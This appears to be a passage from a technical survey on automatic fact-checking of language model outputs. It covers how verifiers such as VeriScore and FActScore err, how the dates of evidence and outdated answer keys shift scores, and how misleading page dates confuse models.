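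The first search result supported or contradicted the claim in only 35.6 percent of cases. This share fell slowly, staying above 30 percent through the fifth result and between 27 and 29 percent for the sixth to ninth, then dropped to 13.3 percent for the tenth. These figures don't show how many verdicts depended on the lower-ranked results, since a lower-ranked result may only repeat a higher one.

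VeriScore reads the title, link and snippet of each search result, where the snippet is the short extract shown with the link. Snippets work well when a page states the claim in similar words. For instance, one snippet gave 1962 as the year Indigenous women in Australia gained the vote, six decades after other women. This was enough to support the claim that they were "not fully enfranchised until much later".

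Snippets work less well for claims that connect several facts. GPT-4o wrote that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, but no snippet included both the stuffed tigers and the era, so the verifier marked the claim unsupported. Other claims require a whole page of evidence. For example, the verifier may have to read a film's full cast list to confirm that an actor was not in it, because no single sentence contains that information.

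More text can also make the verdicts worse. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini ten snippets, twenty snippets, or the five best-matching extracts from the full text of the top five pages. They also tested ElementCheck's more careful procedure, which checks link by link and searches a second time. Human labelers marked about 81 percent of the sentences as supported. The last column is an estimate from the published accuracy figures.

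| Evidence | Supported sentences accepted (%) | Unsupported sentences accepted (%) | All sentences accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten snippets | 94.5 | 83.9 | 92 |
| Twenty snippets | 97.0 | 89.1 | 95 |
| Full-page extracts | 93.3 | 91.1 | 93 |
| Ten snippets, careful procedure | 88.9 | 48.0 | 81 |
| Twenty snippets, careful procedure | 90.7 | 56.8 | 84 |
| Full-page extracts, careful procedure | 89.7 | 58.6 | 84 |

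With twenty snippets or full-page extracts, the verifier accepted even more unsupported sentences than with ten snippets. Wang and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant text that interferes with the model's judgment. The piece-by-piece check probably accounts for much of the improvement in the lower half of the table, which they attribute to the second search. An unsettled sentence already counts as unsupported, so a second search alone can't make the verifier reject more sentences. The experiment used one fairly weak verifier, and a stronger one might make better use of full pages.

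### FActScore's automatic estimators

In 2023 Min and colleagues tested whether software could replace their human fact-checkers. They used two verifiers, ChatGPT and Inst-LLaMA (a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to follow instructions), in three set-ups:

- Without retrieval, the verifier saw only the claim and answered true or false from memory.
- With retrieval, it first received five passages from the person's Wikipedia article.
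- In the ensemble, a claim also had to pass a second test. Another model hid each word of the claim in turn and used Wikipedia text to estimate how likely that word was. If the average probability was too low, the claim failed.

The table shows the estimated scores for the biographies by each system, with the difference from the human score in brackets.

| Estimator | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
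|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Inst-LLaMA, no retrieval | 49.6 (+7.1) | 50.5 (−7.8) | 36.8 (−34.7) |
| Inst-LLaMA, retrieval | 56.6 (+14.1) | 75.4 (+17.1) | 71.6 (+0.1) |
| Inst-LLaMA, ensemble | 41.1 (−1.4) | 58.7 (+0.4) | 61.6 (−9.9) |
| ChatGPT, no retrieval | 82.1 (+39.6) | 90.1 (+31.7) | 74.8 (+3.3) |
| ChatGPT, retrieval | 47.6 (+5.1) | 65.1 (+6.8) | 72.3 (+0.8) |
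| ChatGPT, ensemble | 37.3 (−5.2) | 53.6 (−4.7) | 62.8 (−8.7) |

Without retrieval, both verifiers, ChatGPT and Inst-LLaMA, ranked PerplexityAI last, although humans had ranked it first. Retrieval corrected the order when ChatGPT was the verifier, but Inst-LLaMA still scored ChatGPT's biographies above PerplexityAI's.

Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2 percent, but no single estimator achieved this for all three systems. InstructGPT and ChatGPT required the Inst-LLaMA ensemble, while PerplexityAI required retrieval without the ensemble. Someone scoring a new model without human labels can't know which estimator to choose. Min and colleagues recommend running two and reporting how well they correlate.

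### Errors that cancel

An estimator can match the human average while getting many individual claims wrong. Here $p$ in the coverage formula, $P=pc+(1-p)f$, stands for the share of claims that the source really supports. The average is exactly right whenever the wrong rejections, $p(1-c)$, equal the wrong acceptances, $(1-p)f$, however large both are.

A rough calculation from the Inst-LLaMA ensemble's published scores suggests that, of every 100 claims in ChatGPT's biographies, it wrongly rejected about 12 and wrongly accepted about 12. These errors nearly cancelled out, so its score was off by only 0.4 points. ChatGPT with retrieval made about 15 errors rather than 24, but it wrongly rejected about 4 claims and wrongly accepted about 11, so its score was 6.8 points too high. The ensemble was therefore better here for ranking models, while ChatGPT with retrieval was better for finding the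 errors in a text.

The balance also depends on the model under test. With the same error rates, the ensemble would score PerplexityAI about 6 points too low, because PerplexityAI's biographies contain more supported claims that could be wrongly rejected and fewer unsupported ones that could be wrongly accepted. The ensemble's actual score was 9.9 points too low. For InstructGPT, the same rates would give a score about 8 points too high, but the ensemble's actual score was 1.4 points too low. The error rates must therefore differ between models too. Min and colleagues suggest that they depend on how complex a text is and how closely it resembles human writing.

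Errors also cancel in Wang and colleagues' newer results. With ten snippets, their careful procedure accepted 81 percent of sentences, almost exactly the human figure, even though it accepted nearly half of the unsupported ones.

### The human audit of VeriScore

Amatya and colleagues audited 300 claims, 50 from each of six models. Two annotators worked independently and did not see the automatic verdicts. They judged web support using up to ten search results per claim and no other knowledge.

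Among the 203 claims to which the annotators gave the same label, VeriScore was right about 97 percent of those it had accepted but only 65 percent of those it had rejected. The annotators used only the search results they were given, so the wrong rejections come mostly from misreading the evidence. Gaps in the source would cause additional errors.

The measured precision was therefore probably too low. The verifier accepted 43.5 percent of all claims in the base model's biographies. If the audit's rates applied to all of them, the correct figure would be about 62 percent (0.435 × 0.97 + 0.565 × 0.35). This estimate is only illustrative, because the audit's sample was artificially balanced and its rates exclude claims on which the annotators disagreed. The annotators agreed on just 78 percent of the claims they both labelled, which limits how precisely anyone can measure the verifier's accuracy.

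### Replacing the verifier or the judge

A more accurate verifier can move the score further from the score based on human labels. Wang and colleagues ran their full system with GPT-4o-mini and with GPT-5.1. Switching to GPT-5.1 reduced the share of unsupported sentences accepted from 44 to 20 percent, but also reduced the share of supported sentences accepted from 87 to 67 percent. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two groups, rose from 71.3 to 73.4 percent. The share of all sentences accepted, calculated from these figures, fell from about 78 to 58 percent, while about 81 percent were supported according to the human labels. The models also selected the sentences to check, so the drop may not come entirely from verification, but a difference of 20 points is larger than most gaps between competing models.

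A metric can use different verifiers under the same name. Song and colleagues built VeriScore with GPT-4o as the verifier and also released a version with a small Llama model, while Luo and colleagues run it with GPT-5. Scores from these versions are not directly comparable.

In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) tested whether open models could replace the commercial ones in FActScore. They gave four open verifiers the claims that Min and colleagues' annotators had labelled.

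| Verifier | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | 29.0 |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 17.2 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 15.3 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 | 9.8 |

All four ranked the three systems in the right order but shrank the gaps between them. With Qwen, PerplexityAI's lead over ChatGPT fell from 13.2 points to 2.9, so more similar systems could easily have been ranked in a different order.

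Lage and Ostermann then scored ten models with Olmo as extractor and Gemma as verifier. The results correlated at over 0.99 with both of FActScore's original estimators, although the scores were lower. GPT-4, for example, scored 50.1, compared with 73.1 and 59.9 on the original estimators. The correlation is high mostly because the models' scores vary so widely, from below 20 percent to above 70 on one of the original scales. It can hide changes among models with similar scores. One original estimator scored GPT-4 higher than ChatGPT by 1.5 points, while the other scored it lower by 0.5.

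Scores on short-answer tests also depend on the model that judges the answers. When Amatya and colleagues replaced gpt-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b as the judge, up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA changed. Accuracy rose by only 2 to 6 points, partly because changes in opposite directions cancel and partly because a switch between "incorrect" and "not attempted" doesn't affect accuracy. FactAlign and FLAME swapped first and second place, but they were less than 1.2 points apart under either judge. FactGRPO and FAITH still scored much lower.

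### Faster and agentic verifiers

VeriScore can need about 60 model calls and searches for one response. In *VERIFASTSCORE*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to extract and verify all the claims in one pass. The system searches for each sentence of the response instead of each claim, then gives the model all the snippets at once. This cut the time for extraction and verification from 83 to 9.5 seconds per response.

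Only 17 percent of the pages found by searching for claims also appeared when searching for sentences. VeriFastScore reached the same verdict as VeriScore on 66 percent of VeriScore's claims and a different one on 17.6 percent, and it missed another 15 percent. The two methods' scores correlated at 0.80 for individual responses and at 0.94 for the average scores of 12 models, though some models changed rank. VeriFastScore is therefore good enough for ranking models roughly but much less reliable for scoring a single answer. Because it was trained on VeriScore's verdicts, these correlations measure its agreement with VeriScore rather than its accuracy.

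Agentic verifiers decide when to search. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to group claims about the same subject and state their confidence in each claim. If the model is highly confident in every claim in a group, it gives verdicts from memory. Otherwise it searches, summarizes the evidence in a short note and reuses the note for related claims. The table shows results on a benchmark with human labels, except that the search counts are averages over this benchmark and another one. The FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore pipelines were run with GPT-4.1.

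| Verifier | Searches per response | Unsupported claims accepted (%) | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 0 | 90 | 54 |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 0 | 61 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 0 | 42 | 72 |
| SAFE | 107 | 66 | 62 |
| VeriScore | 19 | 50 | 61 |
| FActScore | 36 | 47 | 65 |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 36 | 65 |
| EAVer with Qwen3-8B | 3 | 36 | 74 |

EAVer had the highest macro-F1 with the fewest searches of any system that searched, but it accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. GPT-4.1 had a higher macro-F1 on its own than in any of the three pipelines. VeriScore accepted fewer unsupported claims than GPT-4.1 on its own, so it probably lost points by rejecting supported ones. The comparison is approximate because Zheng and colleagues scored only claims whose wording was close to a claim in the benchmark. FActScore's claims often did not match, so its figures cover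 a different selection of claims.

VeriScore looks far more lenient on this benchmark than in the audit by Amatya and colleagues, where nearly all the claims it accepted were correct. The audit's annotators saw only the search results, so they counted a verdict as right if it agreed with those results. The benchmark compares verdicts with labels fixed in advance, so a verdict based on misleading search results counts as wrong. The verifier models and the mix of claims may also have differed.

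EAVer's stated confidence only partly predicted its accuracy. On the other benchmark, whose labels come from VeriScore, it was right on 85 percent of high-confidence claims, 67 percent of medium-confidence ones and 80 percent of low-confidence ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence claims often concern familiar subjects and lead to broad searches. For example, a search on whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 finds pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922.

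Turning off the confidence rule on the human-labelled benchmark raised searches from 4.1 to 7.7 per response, while the share of unsupported claims accepted stayed at about 36 percent. Skipping searches therefore did little harm in this test, but it could do more if the verifier and the model under test had learned the same mistake, since a confident verifier would then accept the claim without searching.

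## The date of the evidence

A verifier that read every page correctly could still accept a claim one year and reject it the next, because both the world and the knowledge source change. On 30 August 2024, the Wikipedia page of the ice hockey player Jordan Harris listed the Columbus Blue Jackets as his team. By 8 July 2025, it listed the Boston Bruins. A scorer using the 2024 text would accept "Harris plays for the Blue Jackets" and reject "Harris plays for the Bruins", while one using the 2025 text would do the opposite. The example comes from *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on date labels described below.

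### Five dates

Whether such a verdict is fair depends on five dates. The table adds an invented model and an invented scorer to the Harris example.

| Date | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question time | The time the question asks about | 16 July 2025 |
| Training cutoff | The end of the model's training data | December 2024 |
| Response date | When the model wrote its answer | 20 July 2025 |
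| Text date | The time that the page's text describes | 8 July 2025 |
| Collection date | When the scorer downloaded the page | 1 October 2026 |

This model would probably answer "Blue Jackets", which was true at its training cutoff but false at question time. The scorer has the right page, so it would reject the answer. If the scorer had instead downloaded an old mirror of the 2024 page on the same day in October 2026, the evidence would support the wrong answer. The evidence date is therefore the date of the text, not the date of the download.

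Two of the five dates are hard to pin down. A model's knowledge often ends earlier than its developer's stated cutoff, according to earlier work cited in *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025). *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimates this effective cutoff by testing how well a model predicts dated versions of the same texts and picking the month whose versions it predicts best. The text date is uncertain because Wikipedia doesn't date individual sentences, as *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (2025) points out. A snapshot from July 2025 can contain a sentence that nobody has updated since 2019, so the snapshot's date is only the latest date its text could describe.

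### Support at a date

The FActScore definition uses a single knowledge source $C$. Adding a date $t$ to it gives

$$P_{C,t}(y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}s_{C,t}(a_i)$$

where $s_{C,t}(a)$ equals 1 if the version of the source at evidence date $t$ supports claim $a$, and 0 otherwise. Between two evidence dates, some claims gain support and others lose it. If $G$ claims gain support and $L$ lose it, the precision of the unchanged text moves by $(G-L)/T$.

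Suppose one of the seven web-supported claims in Biography A is that its subject directs a museum. A successor takes over, web pages report the change, and the verifier now rejects the claim. Precision falls from 7/10 = 0.7 to 6/10 = 0.6, and F1@5 falls from 0.82 to 0.75, although nobody has edited the biography. The lower score is right if the model wrote the biography after the handover, because the claim was already false, but the formula gives the same score if the model wrote it earlier, when the claim was true.

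A score can also stay the same when individual verdicts change. Web search found no evidence for one true claim in Biography A. If a new page confirmed that claim in the same month as the handover, two verdicts would change but precision would stay at 0.7.

Wikipedia's editing history contains many real cases of this kind. For *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021), researchers used a classifier to pick out 305,000 edited sentences from popular articles and the articles they mention. Annotators then marked the edits that changed a fact, so that one version of the sentence supports a claim and the other doesn't. Some of these edits record a change in the world, while others correct an earlier mistake. Oh and colleagues don't know what share of their own data each kind makes up.

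Claims differ in how they react to newer evidence:

| Kind of claim | Example | Effect of newer evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in the past | "She was born in 1961" | The verdict should stay the same unless the source fills a gap or corrects a mistake |
| True for an interval | "She is the museum's director" | Support ends after the handover |
| Checkable only later | "The museum will reopen in May" | Support or contradiction appears after the event |
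| Corrected by later research | "The drug shortens the illness" | Support can turn into contradiction |

Some claims, such as who holds an office, are true only for a period. A scorer with a list of past and present office-holders can distinguish outdated answers from invented ones. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a Wikidata snapshot from April 2026 to sort answers by whether they name the current holder, a past holder or nobody on the list.

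One way to avoid relying on overturned studies when checking research claims, such as the 1998 ginkgo paper or early work on COVID-19 treatments, is to ignore older literature. *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* reproduces results on health questions from a system that used only literature published after a chosen year. When the starting year moved from 1980 to 2020, F1 rose from 50.0 to 58.7 percent, but precision fell from 64.2 to 59.7 percent.

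### Snapshots and live search

Suppose the museum's director changed in mid-2025. A model with a training cutoff in January 2024 names the previous director, while one with a cutoff in January 2026 names the new one.

| Evidence | Older model's claim | Newer model's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot from 2024 | Supported | Unsupported |
| Live search in 2026, current pages only | Unsupported | Supported |

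Checking answers against a snapshot favours models whose knowledge ends near the snapshot's date, while checking against live search favours models with recent knowledge. If the user wants to know who the director is today, live search gives the right verdict, and the snapshot verdict is right only for a question about 2024.

An old snapshot also penalizes correct claims about later events. Suppose a newer model writes a biography with 25 claims about events before the snapshot, and the snapshot supports 20 of them, for a precision of 0.8. If the model adds five correct claims about later events, the snapshot can't support them, and precision falls to 20/30, or 0.67. With current evidence for those five claims, it would rise to 25/30, or 0.83. An older model trained before these events would leave them out, which doesn't lower its precision.

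Old snapshots are still in use. In their October 2026 study, Amatya and colleagues used Wikipedia articles from 2023, and the index in their FactAlign test dates from December 2021. Their comparison of web search with Wikipedia therefore probably changed the evidence date as well as the source. The date may have had little effect on their results. Web search supported nearly all the claims that the 2023 articles supported, so few claims seem to have gone out of date. Biographies consist largely of facts fixed in the past, and the models came from a 2024 base model whose training data could include little about later events.

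Live search has the opposite problem, because its results change. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) repeated searches for 2,000 questions after about three months. The overlap between the old and new top three links, measured as shared links divided by all distinct links, was 0.47 on one question set and 0.40 on the other. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) repeated its searches after about two months and found an overlap of 45 percent for ordinary Google results and less for AI search products.

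Verdicts don't necessarily change when the search results do. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* calibrated a judging system on old search results, and the system's error rate stayed within the target on new ones. But the questions came from TriviaQA and HotpotQA, two older collections that mostly ask about settled facts, so the test provides little evidence about claims that stop being true over time.

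Some benchmarks combine live search with a fixed date. *SciHazard* (2026) excludes pages published after 15 April 2026 and stores every search result, so anyone can repeat the scoring with the same evidence. *VistaHop* (2026) writes an explicit date into any question whose answer may change, and records the search provider, the time and the ranked results. Both approaches make scores easier to reproduce, but stored results still become outdated.

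Live search also returns old pages. A 2023 article that names the former museum director stays online after the handover, and a verifier that accepts any claim that at least one passage supports will accept the outdated claim. Biography A's score falls to 0.6 only if the verifier identifies which page is current.

### Misleading collection dates

Oh and colleagues tested whether a date label alone can make a model choose the wrong version of a page. They gave models excerpts from two revisions of the same Wikipedia page, each with its revision date and a collection date. They asked about a day when the newer revision already existed, for example which team Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. They then swapped the two collection dates and changed nothing else.

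| | Older revision | Newer revision |
|---|---|---|
| Team in the text | Columbus Blue Jackets | Boston Bruins |
| Revision date | 30 August 2024 | 8 July 2025 |
| Collection dates before the swap | 17 July 2025 | 16 July 2025 |
| Collection dates after the swap | 16 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 |

On 595 pages, the swap lowered the share of correct answers by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points in five open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, even though the revision dates still showed which text was newer. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1 to 28.3 percent and Phi-4 from 51.0 to 3.7 percent. The models mostly switched to the outdated answer, whose share rose by 37.6 to 49.8 points.

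The researchers then varied the test to find out why:

| Test | Pages or records | Fall in correct answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original swap | 595 | 37.6 to 51.4 |
| Original swap, new pages | 128 | 38.3 to 53.1 |
| Question day and the day before | 497 | 29.0 to 39.6 |
| Instruction to ignore the collection date | 128 | 37.9 to 50.8 |
| Statement that both texts are archived revisions | 128 | 42.2 to 57.8 |
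| Question date with the month as a word | 128 | 31.6 to 53.1 |
| Invented people and organizations | 128 | 92.2 to 95.7 |

In the original swap, the models could have preferred whichever page had the earlier collection date. That can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appears in the test with the day before the question, where the misleading date is the later of the two. The effect persists when the month is written as a word, so it doesn't require matching strings of digits. It also occurs with invented entities, so it doesn't depend on what a model remembers.

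The models seem to favor a collection date on or near the day in the question. When neither date matched that day and one was only six days closer, four of the five models still lost 28.2 to 38.9 points, while Qwen2.5-7B was unaffected. When both dates were months after the question, swapping them changed the results by at most 2.7 points.

Reasoning before answering reduced Qwen3.5-35B's loss from 30.1 to 11.1 points, but another reasoning model, Nemotron-3-Nano, still lost 51.8 points. For the strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the swap changed accuracy on 128 Wikipedia pages by at most 2.3 points. On the invented records, both answered every question correctly at high reasoning effort. At low effort, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14.1 points, mostly because longer wording failed the exact-match test. The right answer still appeared in 99.6 percent of its responses.

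The study doesn't measure how often misleading dates cause errors in practice, since Oh and colleagues assigned those dates themselves and had the models answer questions instead of checking claims. The results are still a warning for factuality scoring, where small open models often serve as verifiers. The simplest precaution is to leave collection dates out of the verifier's input. Even a true collection date, shown on both revisions, lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 15.2 points compared with showing none, though the difference was statistically reliable for only three of the five models.

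A scorer can also select the right revision with ordinary code before the model reads anything. For questions about the earlier date, this raised accuracy by 15.0 to 30.9 points compared with supplying both revisions without collection dates. But the selected revision may contain a mistake that editors later corrected.

### Conflicting pages from different dates

A web search usually returns a mixture of old, new and loosely related pages. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied how models handle this mixture in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*. They took 144 questions about fast-changing facts from three existing benchmarks and let 13 models search the web. GPT-5.4 did best, answering 70.1 percent correctly.

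To find the causes of the failures, they first set aside cases where the answer key was out of date. For the rest, they checked whether the search had found the necessary evidence, then ran the model again with only that evidence. If the model answered correctly this time but failed when the other pages were restored, they attributed the failure to those pages. This was the main source of failure for the two leading models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often had the right page but took a wrong answer from another.

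A second experiment used fixed sets of pages and no live search. One question concerns the record for Album of the Year wins at the Grammy Awards. Hu and colleagues mixed the pages that contain the answer with four kinds of misleading page:

- Outdated pages, such as one from before February 2024 that has Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea tied on four wins.
- Off-target pages, often newer than the right one, such as a 2026 page on the artist with the most wins.
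- Republished pages, which are outdated pages with a fresh date.
- Fabricated pages, in which a language model has replaced the correct name or another detail.

| Pages in addition to the right ones | GPT-5.4-mini (% correct) | Qwen3.8-27B (% correct) | GLM-4.7-Flash (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 70.1 | 64.2 |
| Outdated | 64.6 | 63.9 | 56.8 |
| Outdated and off-target | 55.6 | 61.8 | 51.4 |
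| All four kinds, web addresses visible | 43.1 | 43.1 | 34.8 |
| All four kinds, web addresses hidden | 34.0 | 34.7 | 28.6 |

Outdated pages alone had a limited effect on accuracy, probably because a model can usually get the answer right by using the newest page. This fails when a newer page answers a slightly different question or has a false date. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of the correct and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Swapping the web domains of the correct and altered pages lowered it by 23.6 points. The models evidently relied on labels as well as content, as in the collection-date study.

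Having a model judge each page before answering helped in some cases. With all four kinds of misleading page and visible addresses, it raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 43.1 to 57.6 percent but lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's from 34.8 to 19.8 percent. Hu and colleagues left larger models out of this experiment because of the cost, so the best current models may do better.

A verifier could be easier to mislead than these question-answering models, because it starts from a claim and looks for support. For example, the claim "Coyne and Ghenea share the record" matches the outdated page almost word for word. If verifiers often accept such claims, live search scores some of older models' outdated claims as correct and understates the advantage of newer models.

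### Predicting when a claim expires

If scorers could identify claims that are likely to be out of date, they could treat them more cautiously. In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) trained small language models to predict how long a fact stays true. "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens", for instance, stays true for four years. The training examples came from Wikidata, which records when facts start and stop being true, and from news articles that mention durations.

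They tested the method on 322 questions, about half of which had different answers in 2018 and 2021. Their best models predicted the duration to within three years for 65 percent of the facts, compared with 11 percent for a baseline that always guessed the average. Some errors were very large, and the mean error was more than eight years.

The predictions served to lower a model's confidence in answers that might have expired:

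$$c'=c\cdot\Pr(d\ge m)$$

Here $c$ is the original confidence, $d$ is the fact's duration and $m$ is the time between the end of the training data and the question. If a model is 80 percent confident in an answer, its training data ended three years before the question, and facts of this kind have a 25 percent chance of lasting three years or more, the adjusted confidence is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. The adjustment roughly halved the gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.265 to 0.131 for a model that answered from memory and from 0.433 to 0.235 for one that looked up answers in Wikipedia.

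In another test, Zhang and Choi replaced the 2018 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2021 and kept the same question-answering model. Accuracy on the 2021 answers rose only from 17.1 to 19.6 percent. With the 2018 copy, the model had reached 37.9 percent on the 2018 answers. Newer evidence helps little if a system doesn't find or recognize the new answer in it, and this may apply to verifiers too.

For factuality scoring, $m$ would be the time between the response date and the evidence date. A scorer could flag every claim that has probably expired in that time and report those claims separately. Zhang and Choi acknowledge that the method ignores when a fact began. A director three years into a typical four-year term has about one year left, but the formula treats the appointment as new.

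### Scoring the same text at several evidence dates

The most direct way to measure date effects would be to score the same long responses against snapshots from different dates. A limited literature search found no experiment that does this, but two studies come close.

In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) stored an AI agent's work on 77 everyday tasks, such as choosing products and planning trips, and scored it three times against the live web. The average score fell from 68.98 percent to 63.01 percent after 20 days and 61.42 percent after 30. Scores from fresh agent runs 30 days apart showed no systematic decline, so the fall probably came from changes to web pages, not stricter judging. These scores rate finished work rather than factual precision, and prices and availability change much faster than most facts in a biography.

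ExAnte checks short claims against two versions of a Wikipedia page, the latest one and one from a chosen date. Liu and colleagues asked models for facts about a topic using only information from before that date. Depending on the model and the prompt, 10 to 23 percent of responses contained a claim that the latest version supported but the earlier one didn't. The study aimed to catch models using later knowledge, so it doesn't report how precision differs between the two versions. Liu and colleagues also picked topics that had changed a great deal, which probably makes the differences larger than usual.

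An experiment on long responses could work as follows:

1. Collect responses from models with different training cutoffs, on subjects that change quickly and on subjects that don't.
2. Extract the claims once and use the same list throughout.
3. Check every claim against Wikipedia snapshots from several years, with the same search method and verifier. Repeat the check on one snapshot to see how many verdicts change by chance.
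4. Count the claims that gain support and those that lose it, separately for each kind of claim.
5. Have people examine a sample of the changed verdicts to see whether the world changed, an editor corrected or added something, or the verifier made a mistake.

For a ranking, the important quantity is how differently two models react to the change of date:

$$D=\big(P_{1,t_2}-P_{1,t_1}\big)-\big(P_{2,t_2}-P_{2,t_1}\big)$$

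Suppose a newer model scores 0.68 with a 2023 snapshot and 0.74 with a 2026 snapshot, while an older model goes from 0.70 to 0.62. Then $D$ is 0.06 − (−0.08) = 0.14, and the newer model overtakes the older one. If $D$ were close to zero for most pairs of models, an old snapshot would be good enough for ranking them even if its absolute scores were wrong.

Claims about fixed past facts, such as birth dates, would serve as a control, because even they can gain support as Wikipedia grows each year. Subtracting the change in their support would give a rough estimate of how much change comes from new events, although Wikipedia's coverage of recent events may grow faster than its coverage of older ones.

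## Answer keys that go out of date

On a benchmark with an answer key, the evidence date is the day someone wrote the key. SelfAware, a question set from 2023, includes the question of which country has the most people, and the answer in its key is China. In a United Nations brief, *India overtakes China as the world's most populous country*, Hertog, Gerland and Wilmoth (2023) expected India to pass China in April 2023. A model now loses the point if it answers "India" and gets it if it answers "China" based on older knowledge.

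This key was probably out of date from the start, because SelfAware appeared a month or more after the expected crossover and drew on older question sets. Nobody can say exactly when the right answer changed. India's last census was in 2011, and Hertog and colleagues describe the crossover date as approximate and subject to revision.

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, found similar cases in six popular question sets, including these:

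| Question set | Question | Key | Answer in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Which city hosts the next Winter Olympics? | Beijing | Milan |
| TriviaQA | Who is the Attorney General for England and Wales? | Dominic Grieve | Richard Hermer |
| SQuAD | What is the largest economy in Africa? | Nigeria | South Africa |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Where does Karin Stoltenberg's husband work? | United Nations | He has died |

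The first answer is out of date again because Milan held its Games in February 2026. The last question no longer has a valid answer, so updating the key wouldn't fix it.

### Three measures of an outdated key

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how much this matters on five benchmarks. They tested eight models released between July 2023 and September 2024: GPT-4o-mini and seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The procedure had four steps:

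1. A language model picked out the time-sensitive questions, which have a checkable answer that can change.
2. On 18 and 19 July 2025, a search program looked for the current answer to each one, first in Wikipedia and then through Google.
3. The eight models answered the same questions.
4. A judge compared the key, the current answer and the model's answer in pairs, and decided whether each pair stated the same fact.

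For question $i$ of $N$ time-sensitive questions, let $y_i$ be the answer in the key, $y_i^*$ the current answer and $\hat{y}_i$ the model's answer. The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The three measures are

$$\text{Dataset Drift Score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[y_i\neq y_i^*]$$

$$\text{Evaluation Misleading Rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i=y_i^*\ \text{and}\ \hat{y}_i\neq y_i]$$

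$$\text{Temporal Alignment Gap}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\big(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i=y_i^*]-\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i=y_i]\big)$$

The drift score is the share of answers in the answer key that differ from the current answer. The misleading rate is the share of questions on which a model loses a point for giving the correct current answer. The gap is the model's accuracy against current answers minus its accuracy against the answer key.

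Suppose the answers to three of ten questions have changed since the key was written. A model gives the new answer to two of these and the old answer to the third. It also gets four of the other seven right. The drift score is 0.3 and the misleading rate is 0.2. Accuracy is 6/10 against current answers and 5/10 against the key, a gap of 0.1. The gap is smaller than the misleading rate because the model also gains a point under the key for its old answer. In general, the share of questions on which a model gains a point this way equals the misleading rate minus the gap.

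| Benchmark | Released | Time-sensitive questions | Drift score (%) | Misleading rate, lowest to highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 251 of 11,313 | 37.05 | 9.16 to 19.92 |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 450 of 3,270 | 63.78 | 7.56 to 17.11 |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 798 of 7,830 | 24.19 | 9.52 to 24.06 |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 160 of 817 | 36.88 | 8.13 to 23.13 |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 276 of 2,475 | 28.26 | 10.51 to 22.46 |

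The gap was positive in 28 of the 40 pairings of a model with a benchmark, meaning the model matched the current answers more often than the key. Some exceptions were large. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.00 percent against the key but only 57.56 percent against current answers. Under the old key, it lost 7.56 points for correct answers and gained 20.00 points for outdated ones.

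### The effect on a whole benchmark

These percentages cover only the time-sensitive questions. If a benchmark has $M$ questions in total, replacing the old key with current answers changes a model's overall accuracy by

$$\Delta A=\text{gap}\times\frac{N}{M}$$

Jiang and colleagues use the same adjustment in an appendix. The table applies it to two of their models.

| Benchmark | Time-sensitive share (%) | GPT-4o-mini, gap | GPT-4o-mini, overall change | Llama-3.1-8B, gap | Llama-3.1-8B, overall change |
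|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2.22 | 7.57 | +0.17 | −3.59 | −0.08 |
| BoolQ | 13.76 | 4.44 | +0.61 | −12.44 | −1.71 |
| Natural Questions | 10.19 | 13.04 | +1.33 | 0.12 | +0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 19.58 | 15.62 | +3.06 | −2.50 | −0.49 |
| SelfAware | 11.15 | 14.86 | +1.66 | 6.52 | +0.73 |

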